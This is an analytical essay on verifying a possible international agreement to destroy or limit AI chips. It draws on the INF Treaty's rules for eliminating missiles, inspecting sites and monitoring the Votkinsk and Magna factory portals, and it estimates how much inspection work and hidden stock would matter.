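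An owner could also disable a chip electronically, for example by burning out internal connections. This would be cheap, but the memory might survive, and an inspector could not see whether the damage was permanent.

Existing standards for destroying electronics are only partly useful here because they are meant to protect data. The *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguish three levels. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands, purging makes it unrecoverable even in a laboratory, and destroying also makes the storage device unusable. A cleared or purged device still works, so only the last level is relevant to disarmament. The U.S. National Security Agency requires classified solid-state drives to be reduced to particles of about 2 millimeters, since a larger fragment may still contain readable data. Processors could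 be shredded more coarsely because a fragment of a logic die cannot calculate anything. Negotiators could still adopt the 2-millimeter standard, as machines that meet it already exist. They would first have to check that the machines can handle a thick server module, and crews would probably need to remove the metal heat sinks.

### Warheads, data and model weights

The two superpowers destroyed missiles but kept the nuclear explosives. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads and required the owners only to remove them from the missiles. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*, the owners could use the warheads and guidance systems in weapons that the treaty did not limit. Secrecy was probably one reason, since neither government would have wanted foreign inspectors to study its warheads.

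The owner of a data center would have a similar concern about customers' files and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so any remaining data would be on storage drives. The owner could remove the drives before the inspectors arrived, much as a missile crew could remove the warhead, without interfering with the destruction of the chips.

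The comparison is weaker in other respects. Moving a warhead from a missile to a bomber does not create a second warhead, but an owner can copy model weights to any number of drives, and no inspector could confirm that the last copy was gone. Many weights are also public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and they do not think governments could prevent people from using the ones developers have released openly.

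Running a saved model does not take many chips either. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Destroying a data center would limit how many people could use a model at once and how quickly its owner could train a successor, but the owner would still have the model. To get rid of a particular dangerous model, governments would need a separate rule, and destroying hardware would do little to verify compliance with it.

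### Certified destruction in the MIRI draft

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues keeps most AI chips in service, but Article V(7) covers those that are broken, surplus or otherwise decommissioned. Such a chip counts as a working one until the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspection authority, has arranged certification of its destruction. Countries could destroy chips only under oversight and by approved methods, and a destruction certificate would record each case. Nobody could salvage or resell the components without express permission.

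This is stricter than the INF rule for accidents. If a missile was lost or destroyed by accident, its owner had 48 hours to report the type, approximate place and circumstances, and the other country could inspect the site. The stricter rule makes sense for chips because they fail often enough in normal use that a country could hide many of them by reporting them as broken, and an inspector who visited the place where a chip had failed would learn nothing.

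The certificates would depend on each country's register of its larger clusters, which would include the chips' serial numbers where they exist. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so an owner could not secretly swap chips on the way to a shredder.

The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an annex that nobody has written. It also allows "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction, which could mean anything from a cracked die to an electronic lock. The INF negotiators settled such details for each type of missile, down to the length of chassis to cut off. A chip annex would need updates as manufacturers released new designs, whereas the INF list of missiles was fixed.

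Scher and colleagues expect an AI chip to last only a few years. If they are right, most chips now in service would need a certificate under Article V(7) within a decade, and governments would have to build a system for destroying millions of them anyway.

### One server, then 100,000 chips

No government has published a procedure for destroying AI chips under foreign inspection. The following sketch adapts the missile protocol to a standard server with eight H100s:

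1. **Notice.** The owner sends the serial numbers of the eight modules and of the switch chips 30 days in advance.
2. **Data removal.** The owner takes out the storage drives.
3. **Identification.** Inspectors disconnect the server from every outside network, start it from their own software and compare the serial numbers with the register.
4. **Function test.** The inspectors fill the memory and run a calculation whose answer and normal running time they already know.
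5. **Dismantling.** Technicians pull out the modules and remove the heat sinks. Inspectors photograph each package and keep it in sight from then on.
6. **Shredding.** Technicians feed the modules and switch chips into a shredder. Inspectors sieve the debris and send back any piece that is too large.
7. **Signature.** Both sides sign a certificate with the serial numbers, and the owner sends the debris to a smelter.

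The owner could keep the case, ordinary processors, fans and power supplies, as the Soviet Union kept its trucks.

Destroying 100,000 chips, or 12,500 servers, this way would take about 1,170 inspector-days if three inspectors supervised each production line, one for the tests, one for the dismantling and one for the shredder. This estimate assumes that each line runs eight hours a day and finishes a server every 15 minutes, with several servers being tested at once. Each line would then destroy 32 servers, or 256 chips, a day. Six lines with 18 inspectors would finish in 65 working days, or about three months.

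The 15 minutes per server is the most doubtful assumption. If each server took an hour, the total would be about 4,700 inspector-days, and the same 18 people would need a year. Travel, rest days, broken machines and arguments over individual chips would add more time.

American missile inspection teams usually had about ten members. At Davis-Monthan in Arizona, where Soviet teams watched the destruction of cruise missiles, Lajoie described visits of 48 hours, while an American escort officer interviewed by Harahan planned for ten days. If the 129 American visits were of similar length, they took roughly 2,600 to 12,900 inspector-days. By this rough comparison, destroying 100,000 chips might take no more inspection work than destroying the Soviet missiles.

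But the world has many more chips than that. Ten million would take about 117,000 inspector-days at the faster rate. The INF Treaty let each country keep a list of 200 approved inspectors, and that many would need more than two years, even working every weekday. Training a larger force seems possible, since the chips are worth far more than the inspectors' wages. 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

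### Fake and broken chips

An owner could cheat by offering an empty package, a cheaper processor with a false label or a chip that had already failed, and keeping a good one. Missile inspectors faced a milder version of this problem, because missiles are large and the inspectors had photographs and measurements to compare them with. Even so, Soviet inspectors at Davis-Monthan noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than the official photographs showed. The escort officer told Harahan that some training missiles also looked different from others, and that the Soviet team spent about an hour asking why. The inspectors accepted that the training missiles served different purposes and mentioned the differences in their report.

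An AI chip's appearance reveals much less than a missile's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to judge a chip's function from the outside, but they think a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialized multiplication circuits would identify current AI chips. Inspectors could look for these parts by X-raying or opening some of the chip packages.

Serial numbers would catch careless substitutions, but a printed label is easy to copy. A number stored inside the chip is harder to change. Some recent chips, including the H100, also contain a secret key installed at the factory, and can prove their identity by using it to answer a challenge from a computer. But the rival country would have to trust the manufacturer not to have put the same key in a second chip. This would be awkward, because the manufacturer would often be from the country under inspection.

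A function test does not depend on that trust, because a cheaper chip with a false label would take too long on the test calculation or run out of memory. The server has to be disconnected from outside networks during the test, because it could otherwise pass the calculation to real chips elsewhere and return their answer. Inspectors would also need to keep the tested modules in sight all the way to the shredder, as with the rocket stages.

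Broken chips are a harder problem when governments agree to destroy only part of their stock. Suppose a country lists 100,000 chips, of which 10,000 no longer work, and has to destroy half. If it destroys a fair sample, it will keep 45,000 working chips. If it can choose, it will destroy all the broken ones first and keep 50,000 working chips, or 11 percent more. Testing would show how many of the destroyed chips had already failed, but not whether the owner had saved them up to destroy. A better remedy would be to let the rival's inspectors choose which chips to destroy by picking serial numbers at random from the register.

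The INF Treaty avoided this difficulty. Both countries had to destroy every missile on the list, so inspectors did not need to know whether an SS-20 would have flown.

### What closing the building adds

Under the missile treaty, crews destroyed the structures that served the banned missiles, and the country that owned the base could convert the rest of it. Lajoie said that the Soviet Union could turn an SS-20 base into a base for the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile, and that one closed base in Czechoslovakia was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

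An empty data center could be converted too. Its grid connection, transformers and cooling plant would suit ordinary computing, and some of this equipment would suit a factory. But it would also be ready for new AI chips. The building cannot train a model without chips, but if the owner had hidden some or could get newly made ones, keeping the building would save the time it takes to build a new site. The first part of Colossus 2 took about eight months to build, so demolition might delay a well-funded owner by months rather than years.

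One advantage of demolition is that satellites can see it. Governments could remove the transformers and outdoor cooling units and leave the gaps visible for six months, as the INF protocol required for foundations. This would show that the site could not run at full power. But the owner might have moved the chips out a week earlier, and only the certificates would show what had happened to them.

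Removing the power and cooling would be more useful as a precaution against chips that inspectors had missed. An owner who had hidden a hundred thousand H100s would still need a site with about 140 megawatts of power to run them, and a new site of that size is hard to conceal.

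## Counting the stock and finding what was not declared

A destruction certificate covers only the items a country hands over. In 1988, an American inspector could watch an SS-20 explode and still not know whether another was hidden in a warehouse in Siberia. To address this, the INF Treaty required each side to list every missile and its location. Inspectors checked the listed sites, and satellites watched for missiles elsewhere.

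### The declared list

The first lists the two governments exchanged gave figures as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before they signed the treaty. According to Richter, the United States declared 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,836. When they updated the lists the following summer, the totals were 846 and 1,846.

The Soviet total rose by only ten, but the number of shorter-range missiles rose by 31, while intermediate-range ballistic missiles fell by 17 and cruise missiles by four. The ban on production began only when the treaty entered into force in June 1988, so newly produced missiles may explain part of the rise in shorter-range missiles.

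After that, each government had to report every change. The treaty text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required a full update every six months and a notice within 48 hours of each elimination. A country that moved a missile had to finish the move within 25 days. Within 48 hours of the missile's arrival, the country had to report the route, including the missile's location at least once every four days of the trip.

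The treaty also required missiles to be at a listed base or support facility, or on the way between two of them, and neither country could add new bases. A missile found anywhere else was therefore a violation, even if its owner had included it in the total.

### Four kinds of inspection

Baseline inspections checked the list at the start, and elimination inspections covered the destruction. Closeout inspections confirmed that a base had shut, and short-notice inspections were spot checks on open and closed sites. The table combines the rules in the treaty and its inspection protocol with Richter's account.

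| Inspection | When | Minimum notice before the team landed | Time on site | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | 16 hours | 24 hours | Every declared site except missile factories |
| Elimination | During each round of destruction | 72 hours | About ten days on average | Every round |
| Closeout | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | 16 hours | 24 hours | One for each closed site |
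| Short-notice | From the end of August 1988 to May 2001 | 16 hours | 24 hours | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |

The team and its hosts could agree to extend a 24-hour visit by up to eight hours.

For a short-notice inspection, the team landed at an agreed airport and waited at least four hours before naming the site to inspect. By then the hosts had known for at least 20 hours that inspectors were coming, but not where they would go. Once the team named the site, the hosts had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving it and nine hours to get the team there. From Moscow, the team could choose any of 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*.

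When the team arrived, the hosts gave it a count of the missiles and equipment on the site and a diagram showing where they were. Inspectors could open any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. An American team had traveled to six Soviet elimination sites and measured one randomly chosen missile of each type to settle what "big enough" meant. A Soviet team had done the same in the United States. Inspectors could not use their own cameras, so the hosts took pictures for them with instant film, and each side kept a print.

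The rules allowed each country 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. With 20 visits in the first year and about 130 Soviet sites, a given site had roughly a 15 percent chance of a visit that year. But a country that cheated at ten sites would face about an 80 percent chance that inspectors visited at least one of them.

These inspections could not uncover a secret base, because the protocol confined inspectors to the listed sites, within the boundaries the owner had declared. The United States had at first wanted the right to inspect suspicious places anywhere, but dropped the idea in 1987, partly because Soviet officers could then have demanded entry to American defense plants. Each country depended on its satellites and spies to find undeclared sites.

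### What the inspectors found

American teams had 60 days to check the whole Soviet list. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who took part in 34 inspections over two years, said that teams were worn out by the end of this baseline period and that some people had been away from home for two or three months.

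The results generally matched the lists. The teams recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items that the treaty limited. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives totals that add up to 7,771. It lists 5,439 Soviet items, while the Federation of American Scientists lists 5,349. These two figures differ only in the order of two digits, so the gap of 90 is probably a copying error rather than missing missiles.

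The Soviet base at Novosysoyevka, near the Pacific coast, shows how the lists and visits worked together. On 1 July 1988, one train left with 14 SS-12 launchers for Stan'kovo, 7,200 kilometers away, and another took 20 missiles 4,200 kilometers to Saryozek. The last 17 missiles left within a week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American team spent 24 hours at the empty base on 1 October. Inspectors could count the same missiles at Saryozek, so the Soviet Union could not easily have hidden one on the way.

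By the end of May 1991, the United States had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviet Union 230. The State Department puts the totals for all 13 years at 851 and 540. The two sets of figures were probably counted differently, because each side had only 125 short-notice inspections left after May 1991, too few to explain the increase.

### Inspectors from the rival country

The two governments used only their own citizens as inspectors and set up no international secretariat. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency within its Defense Department, and the Soviet Union gave the job to a center in its Ministry of Defense. Major General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet center, described his inspectors as mainly senior officers with long experience with missiles.

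Inspectors recorded facts and noted anything unclear, but only their governments could decide whether the other country was complying. If the governments disagreed, they could take the matter to the Special Verification Commission, a committee of the two countries in Geneva, which met 26 times in 13 years.

The arrangement let each government rely on its own specialists, who had every reason to look hard. But it also let a rival's officers inside military sites, and both sides knew those officers might spy. According to Harahan, the FBI chose one of the American agency's three deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence. The inspection protocol, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without permission from their own government, rather than the one they were inspecting.

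Copying this rule for AI would let Chinese officials report to Beijing on how Google builds its data centers, and American officials report to Washington on Huawei's. A secretariat could limit these disclosures by telling governments only whether the chips matched the list. A secretariat would also suit an agreement with many members. MIRI's draft gives the task to such a secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, because its coalition is meant to grow well beyond two countries.

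But a government that fears a secret AI project may not accept a secretariat's word that there is none. It would want to know who had trained the staff and who had built their instruments. One compromise would be to put at least one inspector from the rival country on each of the secretariat's teams and restrict what the team could carry out of the building. The INF protocol shows that two hostile governments can agree on such restrictions in detail, including who holds the camera.

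### Missiles that were not on the list

Before ratification, American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20 missiles existed. Analysts could count launchers and their garages fairly well from satellite images, but each launcher could fire more than one missile, and spare missiles could be stored in any large building. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was much higher than the 654 missiles that the Soviet Union eventually listed. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, argued that Moscow was hiding missiles.

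The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in March 1988 that the United States could verify the treaty, and in May the Senate approved it 93 to 5. The baseline inspections confirmed only that the declared missiles were where the list put them, so they did not settle the dispute over whether others were hidden. Better evidence is that no hidden SS-20 force has come to light, even though the Soviet Union later broke up and many of its officers became free to talk. Such a force would also have needed launchers and trained crews, and it could not have test-flown its missiles without being noticed.

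Some of the Soviet Union's allies had SS-23s that were not on the Soviet list. Bange's *A Swan Song* counts 53 Soviet SS-23s in East Germany, all of them listed. In 1990, the East German government disclosed that its own army had another 24, equal to a tenth of the 239 that the Soviet Union had declared in total. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and no longer owned them, while Washington complained that Soviet negotiators had never mentioned them.

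The treaty required each party to list the missiles it possessed, so it was at least arguable that missiles held by other governments, such as those of East Germany and Bulgaria, did not belong on the Soviet list. INF inspectors had no right to see these missiles, although American teams were visiting Soviet missile bases in East Germany. The governments that held them destroyed them outside the treaty. According to Richter, East Germany's were gone by November 1991, but Bulgaria's lasted until October 2002, more than a year after INF inspections had ended.

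An agreement on AI chips could easily have the same gap. Chinese companies rent computing capacity abroad, and American companies own data centers in many countries. If each government listed only the chips its companies owned on its own territory, many chips would appear on no list. A safer rule would require both the owner's government and the host government to report each chip, and ban transfers to countries outside the agreement from the day negotiations began.

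### Why a total ban is easier to check

The Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s under the Reykjavik ceiling of 100 warheads. An American satellite photograph of one SS-20 would not have proved a violation, because the missile might have been one of those 33. The United States would have had to find at least 34 and be sure that it had not counted any twice. Under the total ban that replaced the ceiling, a photograph of one SS-20 taken after May 1991 would have been enough to prove a violation.

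This works only if inspectors can recognize the banned item. The permitted SS-25, which the Soviet Union based at some former SS-20 sites, had a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. Inspectors therefore used radiation detectors to tell an SS-25's single warhead from an SS-20's three. Up to six times a year for the first three years, each country could also ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one base so that the insides were visible to satellites.

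A limited agreement can gain some of the same advantage by restricting where items may be. During the eliminations, the superpowers still legally owned hundreds of missiles, but one missile at an unlisted place would have shown cheating. MIRI's limit on chips outside monitored facilities would work the same way. An inspector who found a rack of 24 working H100s in an undeclared building would have proof of a violation without knowing how many chips the country had.

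A plan for each country to scrap half its chips, with no rule about where the rest must be, would be harder to check, because chips found in an unlisted building might belong to the half the owner could keep. Verifying the cut would still require counting every chip the country had, even though the destroyed chips would need no monitoring.

### The arithmetic of hidden stock

A total ban makes cheating easier to prove but also makes undetected cheating more serious. Suppose a country hides a share *u* of its stock and destroys a share *d* of what it declares. The share of the original stock that it keeps is

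(1 − *d*)(1 − *u*) + *u*

The first term is the declared stock the country may keep under the agreement, and the second is the hidden stock. An honest country would keep 1 − *d*, so a country that cheats keeps *u* × *d* more. The table shows the result when a country hides 5 percent.

| Share of declared stock destroyed | An honest country keeps | A country hiding 5 percent keeps | Excess over the honest amount |
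|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 75% | 25% | 28.75% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | No limit |

In the last row, the hidden 5 percent is the country's whole arsenal.

A version of this calculation in online discussions of AI policy adds the hidden 5 percent to the permitted 10, giving 15 percent remaining after a 90 percent cut. That is correct if the 5 percent is counted on top of the declared stock. A country with 100,000 declared chips and 5,000 hidden ones would keep 15,000 after the cut, which is 14.3 percent of its actual total. The two versions differ little when the hidden stock is small, but the gap grows with the amount hidden, so negotiators would need to specify which they meant.

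The formula also shows how accurate a count must be. If governments want to limit a cheat to 10 percent above the permitted amount, they can tolerate a hidden share of up to 10 percent when they cut stocks by half, but only about 1.1 percent when they cut them by 90 percent. The 5 percent accuracy that supporters of partial destruction expect from intelligence agencies would be enough for the 50 percent cut but not for the 90 percent cut.

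Even a fairly large error in the missile count would have mattered little. If the Soviet Union had hidden 5 percent of its SS-20s, it would have kept about 33 missiles with 99 warheads. START I, the 1991 treaty on intercontinental weapons, still allowed each side 6,000 warheads, as Bange notes, so the hidden missiles would have added less than 2 percent to the Soviet total. An agreement that scrapped nearly all AI chips would leave no comparable reserve, so even a small hidden stock could matter.

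### How many AI chips there are

Nobody has published an official count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Google imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five largest American owners had about 14 million of these, and Chinese companies had slightly more than 1 million.

A small percentage error is therefore a large number of chips. If the American companies hid 5 percent of their stock, they would have about 700,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of everything Chinese companies were known to own. Even if governments traced 98.5 percent of the worldwide stock, as Plan A estimates they could, about 300,000 would remain unaccounted for.

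The Chinese figure is especially uncertain. Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, differ by 50 percent in their estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production. Epoch AI's total also leaves out smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

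If each of those 140,000 chips equaled about one H100, they would make up 12 percent of a Chinese stock of 1.14 million. If China left them off its list and destroyed 90 percent of the rest, it would keep about 21 percent of its original capacity, twice what the agreement would allow. However, some of these chips might appear on an honest list. Their owners hide them now because American export rules forbid the sale, and an amnesty could remove that reason.

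Governments would have better information than outside researchers. They could require manufacturers to hand over production and sales records, then subtract from the total the chips that inspectors had seen and those with destruction certificates. Any remainder would be unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium. It works best where a few manufacturers supply everyone, and TSMC makes most AI chips. But China might reasonably distrust records from American companies and their suppliers, just as the United States would distrust Huawei's.

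### Looking for undeclared chips

MIRI's researchers judge that governments could find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, while sites with fewer than 100 might be hard to find. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, along with transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can see. One hundred H100s need about 140 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building or small factory might use.

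To hide 50,000 H100s in small sites of fewer than 100 chips each, a country would need more than 500 buildings, each with technicians who might talk or defect. The slow links between buildings would also make the chips poorly suited to training a large model together.

A country could avoid the power problem by leaving the chips switched off. The 50,000 chips would come in 6,250 standard servers, which would fit in one large warehouse, and an idle warehouse looks much the same from space whether it holds servers or other goods. The chips would be useless in storage, but their owner could install them after leaving the agreement. The SS-20 raised the same difficulty, since American agencies found stored missiles the hardest to count.

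Declared sites would be much easier to check. American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in 60 days, so a similar force could visit the 86 large data centers in Epoch AI's survey in about the same time. Inspectors could not look at every chip in a building that held 100,000 of them, but they could take samples in two directions:

- They could pick 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap.
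- They could pick 300 chips at random from the racks and look for them in the register. If 1 percent of the chips in the building were unlisted, they would again have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

The INF Treaty protected secrets by barring inspectors from any space too small to hold a missile part. The same rule would protect little in a data center, because an AI chip fits in a drawer and inspectors could search every drawer. Negotiators could instead limit searches to rooms with enough power and cooling to run a forbidden cluster, but inspectors would then miss chips in storage.

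MIRI's draft would require register updates every 90 days, twice as often as the INF Treaty did. Chips need more frequent updates because a truck could carry a thousand of them across a border in a day, whereas a missile train needed weeks to cross the Soviet Union.

Between visits, a chip could help show where it was. A trusted computer at a known place would send the chip a challenge that only its secret key could answer, and time the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less would mean the chip was no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. This might show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to the building next door. A chip that was switched off would not answer, but inspectors could then ask for it by serial number on their next visit.

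*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, describes six largely independent verification methods and recommends using several at once. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Some of the technology does not exist yet. The methods that depend on people are the most useful for finding undeclared sites, because a device can monitor only the chips it is attached to.

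### How much uncertainty is tolerable

Some supporters of AI agreements argue that no verification system is perfect, so the amount of doubt a government will accept is a political choice. In the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, for example, the United States wanted the right to about seven on-site inspections a year to check whether tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

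Seven inspections would have been more likely than three to catch a secret test. If seismologists could not explain 100 tremors in a year, and ten of them were secret tests, three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. No calculation could show whether 53 percent was enough, because that depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much the United States would lose if both countries kept testing.

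In 1988 the Senate accepted more doubt on a similar question. Only five senators voted against the treaty, even though US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20 missiles existed. The Senate could tolerate this uncertainty because the United States would have kept thousands of other nuclear weapons even if the highest estimate had been right.

Governments limiting AI would have less freedom to choose how many hidden chips to tolerate. If they were worried mainly about commercial or military advantage, they could accept a few percent, particularly if they kept large monitored stocks of their own. But MIRI's researchers fear that a single secret project could kill everyone. On that view, governments can tolerate a hidden cluster only if it is too small to train a dangerous model. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips might be large enough, but governments also have the best chance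 of finding clusters of that size once somebody switches them on.

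## Monitoring the factory gate

A complete list of missiles would have been of little use if the Soviet Union could secretly build more. The INF Treaty banned production from June 1988, but the factory that had assembled the SS-20 was still building a permitted missile that looked very much like it. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and watched its exits for 13 years. An agreement to destroy AI chips would need similar monitoring, because new chips could replace the destroyed ones and the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and ordinary computers.

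### Two missiles from one factory

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant lies about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, near the Ural Mountains. In 1988 Votkinsk was closed to foreigners. The plant had assembled three of the banned missiles, the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, and was still assembling the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile.

The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike. Their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 meters long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 meters long. An inspector could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage, but the canister covered it. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) explains that the Americans worried the plant might ship an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25.

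Soviet negotiators told the Americans that they would go on building missiles "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, and named Votkinsk as the plant to watch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they also proposed that inspectors weigh, measure and take images of the railcars.

### The rules at the gate

Each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. To make this workable, the inspection protocol required all large shipments to leave through one main exit, the portal, and allowed at most two other exits, which had sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

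The protocol, in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set out the checks:

1. Before a shipment reached the portal, the plant had to declare whether it was big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage, and whether it was in fact a missile.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly carried something else, inspectors could look inside. The plant had to prove that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
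4. If the vehicle carried a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside. The missile stayed in the canister.

The American compound at Votkinsk was 50 yards from the main exit. Each inspection shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and patrols walked the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. In the first year they installed closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared devices that recorded the outline of passing vehicles. The United States chose not to install scales and relied on measurements instead.

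Opening eight canisters a year would have deterred large-scale cheating but could easily have missed a single missile. Suppose the plant shipped 50 missile canisters in a year and five held SS-20s. Eight random openings would have had a 60 percent chance of exposing at least one. If only one canister held an SS-20, the chance would have been 16 percent. X-raying every railcar would have closed this gap, and the United States did not consider its monitoring complete without this step.

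### The CargoScan dispute

The American imaging machine, which had the trade name CargoScan, X-rayed a railcar as a cable pulled it through the building. Inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage from the image. McDonald (2011) gives the energy of the X-rays as 9 million electron volts, roughly a hundred times that of a hospital X-ray.

CargoScan was late. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to construct the building. The two governments did not sign detailed rules for its use until December 1989. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready the following month.

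The Soviets disagreed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander, 2015), a firsthand account by an American inspector, adds that they worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about which design details the images might reveal. *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that they wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions.

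On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured the missile by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. Inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together for more than a week, and Lifflander remembers the guards putting their rifles on the floor while people threw a foam football around. The Soviet Defense Ministry was fining the factory for late delivery, and the factory's managers, who put the total at $27,000, asked half-jokingly whether the Americans would contribute.

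On 9 March the American commander asked the Soviets to open the canister. Inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviets then moved the railcar out without a scan and sent out two more the same day over American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

The governments' experts spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns but still let inspectors use the machine as the treaty allowed. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning every missile that left. According to Lifflander, the United States called the episode an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation.

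The compromise was possible partly because the inspectors needed only the dimensions of one stage, so the machine did not have to reveal how the Soviets had built it. The treaty also gave the inspectors the right to open a canister, which they used successfully on the day the machine could not work.

### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States had no plant like Votkinsk, because it was not building any permitted missile that Soviet inspectors could mistake for a Pershing II. But nearly every right in the treaty was mutual, and the Soviet Union would not have opened one of its most secret factories without getting a monitoring post in return. The treaty therefore required a country with no such plant to open a former missile production plant instead.

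That plant was Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defense plant ever to have Soviet inspectors stationed permanently outside. They arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day as the Americans at Votkinsk, but waited until after the Independence Day holiday to start work.

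Hercules was a private company, and it kept making other rocket motors behind a new double fence nine feet high. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Federation of American Scientists says the inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The Soviets also had the right to install an imaging machine but chose not to.

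The two posts also depended on each other. If the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones, at any time after the second treaty year, both countries would lose the right to monitor. They would regain it if assembly resumed. Officials at each site kept asking how the other side was treating their colleagues, and American commanders flew from Votkinsk to Magna to see for themselves.

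Both INF posts closed on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ended. Americans remained at Votkinsk under START I, which limited the number of SS-25s, so inspectors now tracked permitted missiles rather than looking for a banned one. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the American agency in charge, they no longer used X-rays. They recorded the unique identifier of each missile that left the plant.

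### A product that fits in a pocket

The INF inspectors could ignore almost everything that left a factory, including people on foot, because a missile, unlike an AI chip, needs a very large vehicle. The size limit at Magna corresponds to a volume of about three cubic meters. If each packaged chip took up 100 cubic centimeters with its padding, a container of that size could hold about 30,000 chips, worth roughly $900 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

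Inspectors would therefore have to check every worker, bag, parcel and waste bin at chip plants with thousands of employees. Airport-style scanners might find a finished chip in a bag, but they would be less reliable at finding bare silicon dies, which are thinner than a coin and could be mixed in with thousands of legal ones.

The difficulty of monitoring varies with the stage of production. An AI chip passes through several factories, often in different countries, and a different item leaves each one.

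**Wafer fabrication.** The plant prints many copies of a processor onto a wafer, a silicon disk 30 centimeters across that has room for about 60 H100 dies. Plants carry wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so a box the size of a picnic cooler can hold 1,500 processors. An inspector who opened the box could recognize AI dies by their size and layout. Scher and colleagues think that AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips made with some of the same processes.

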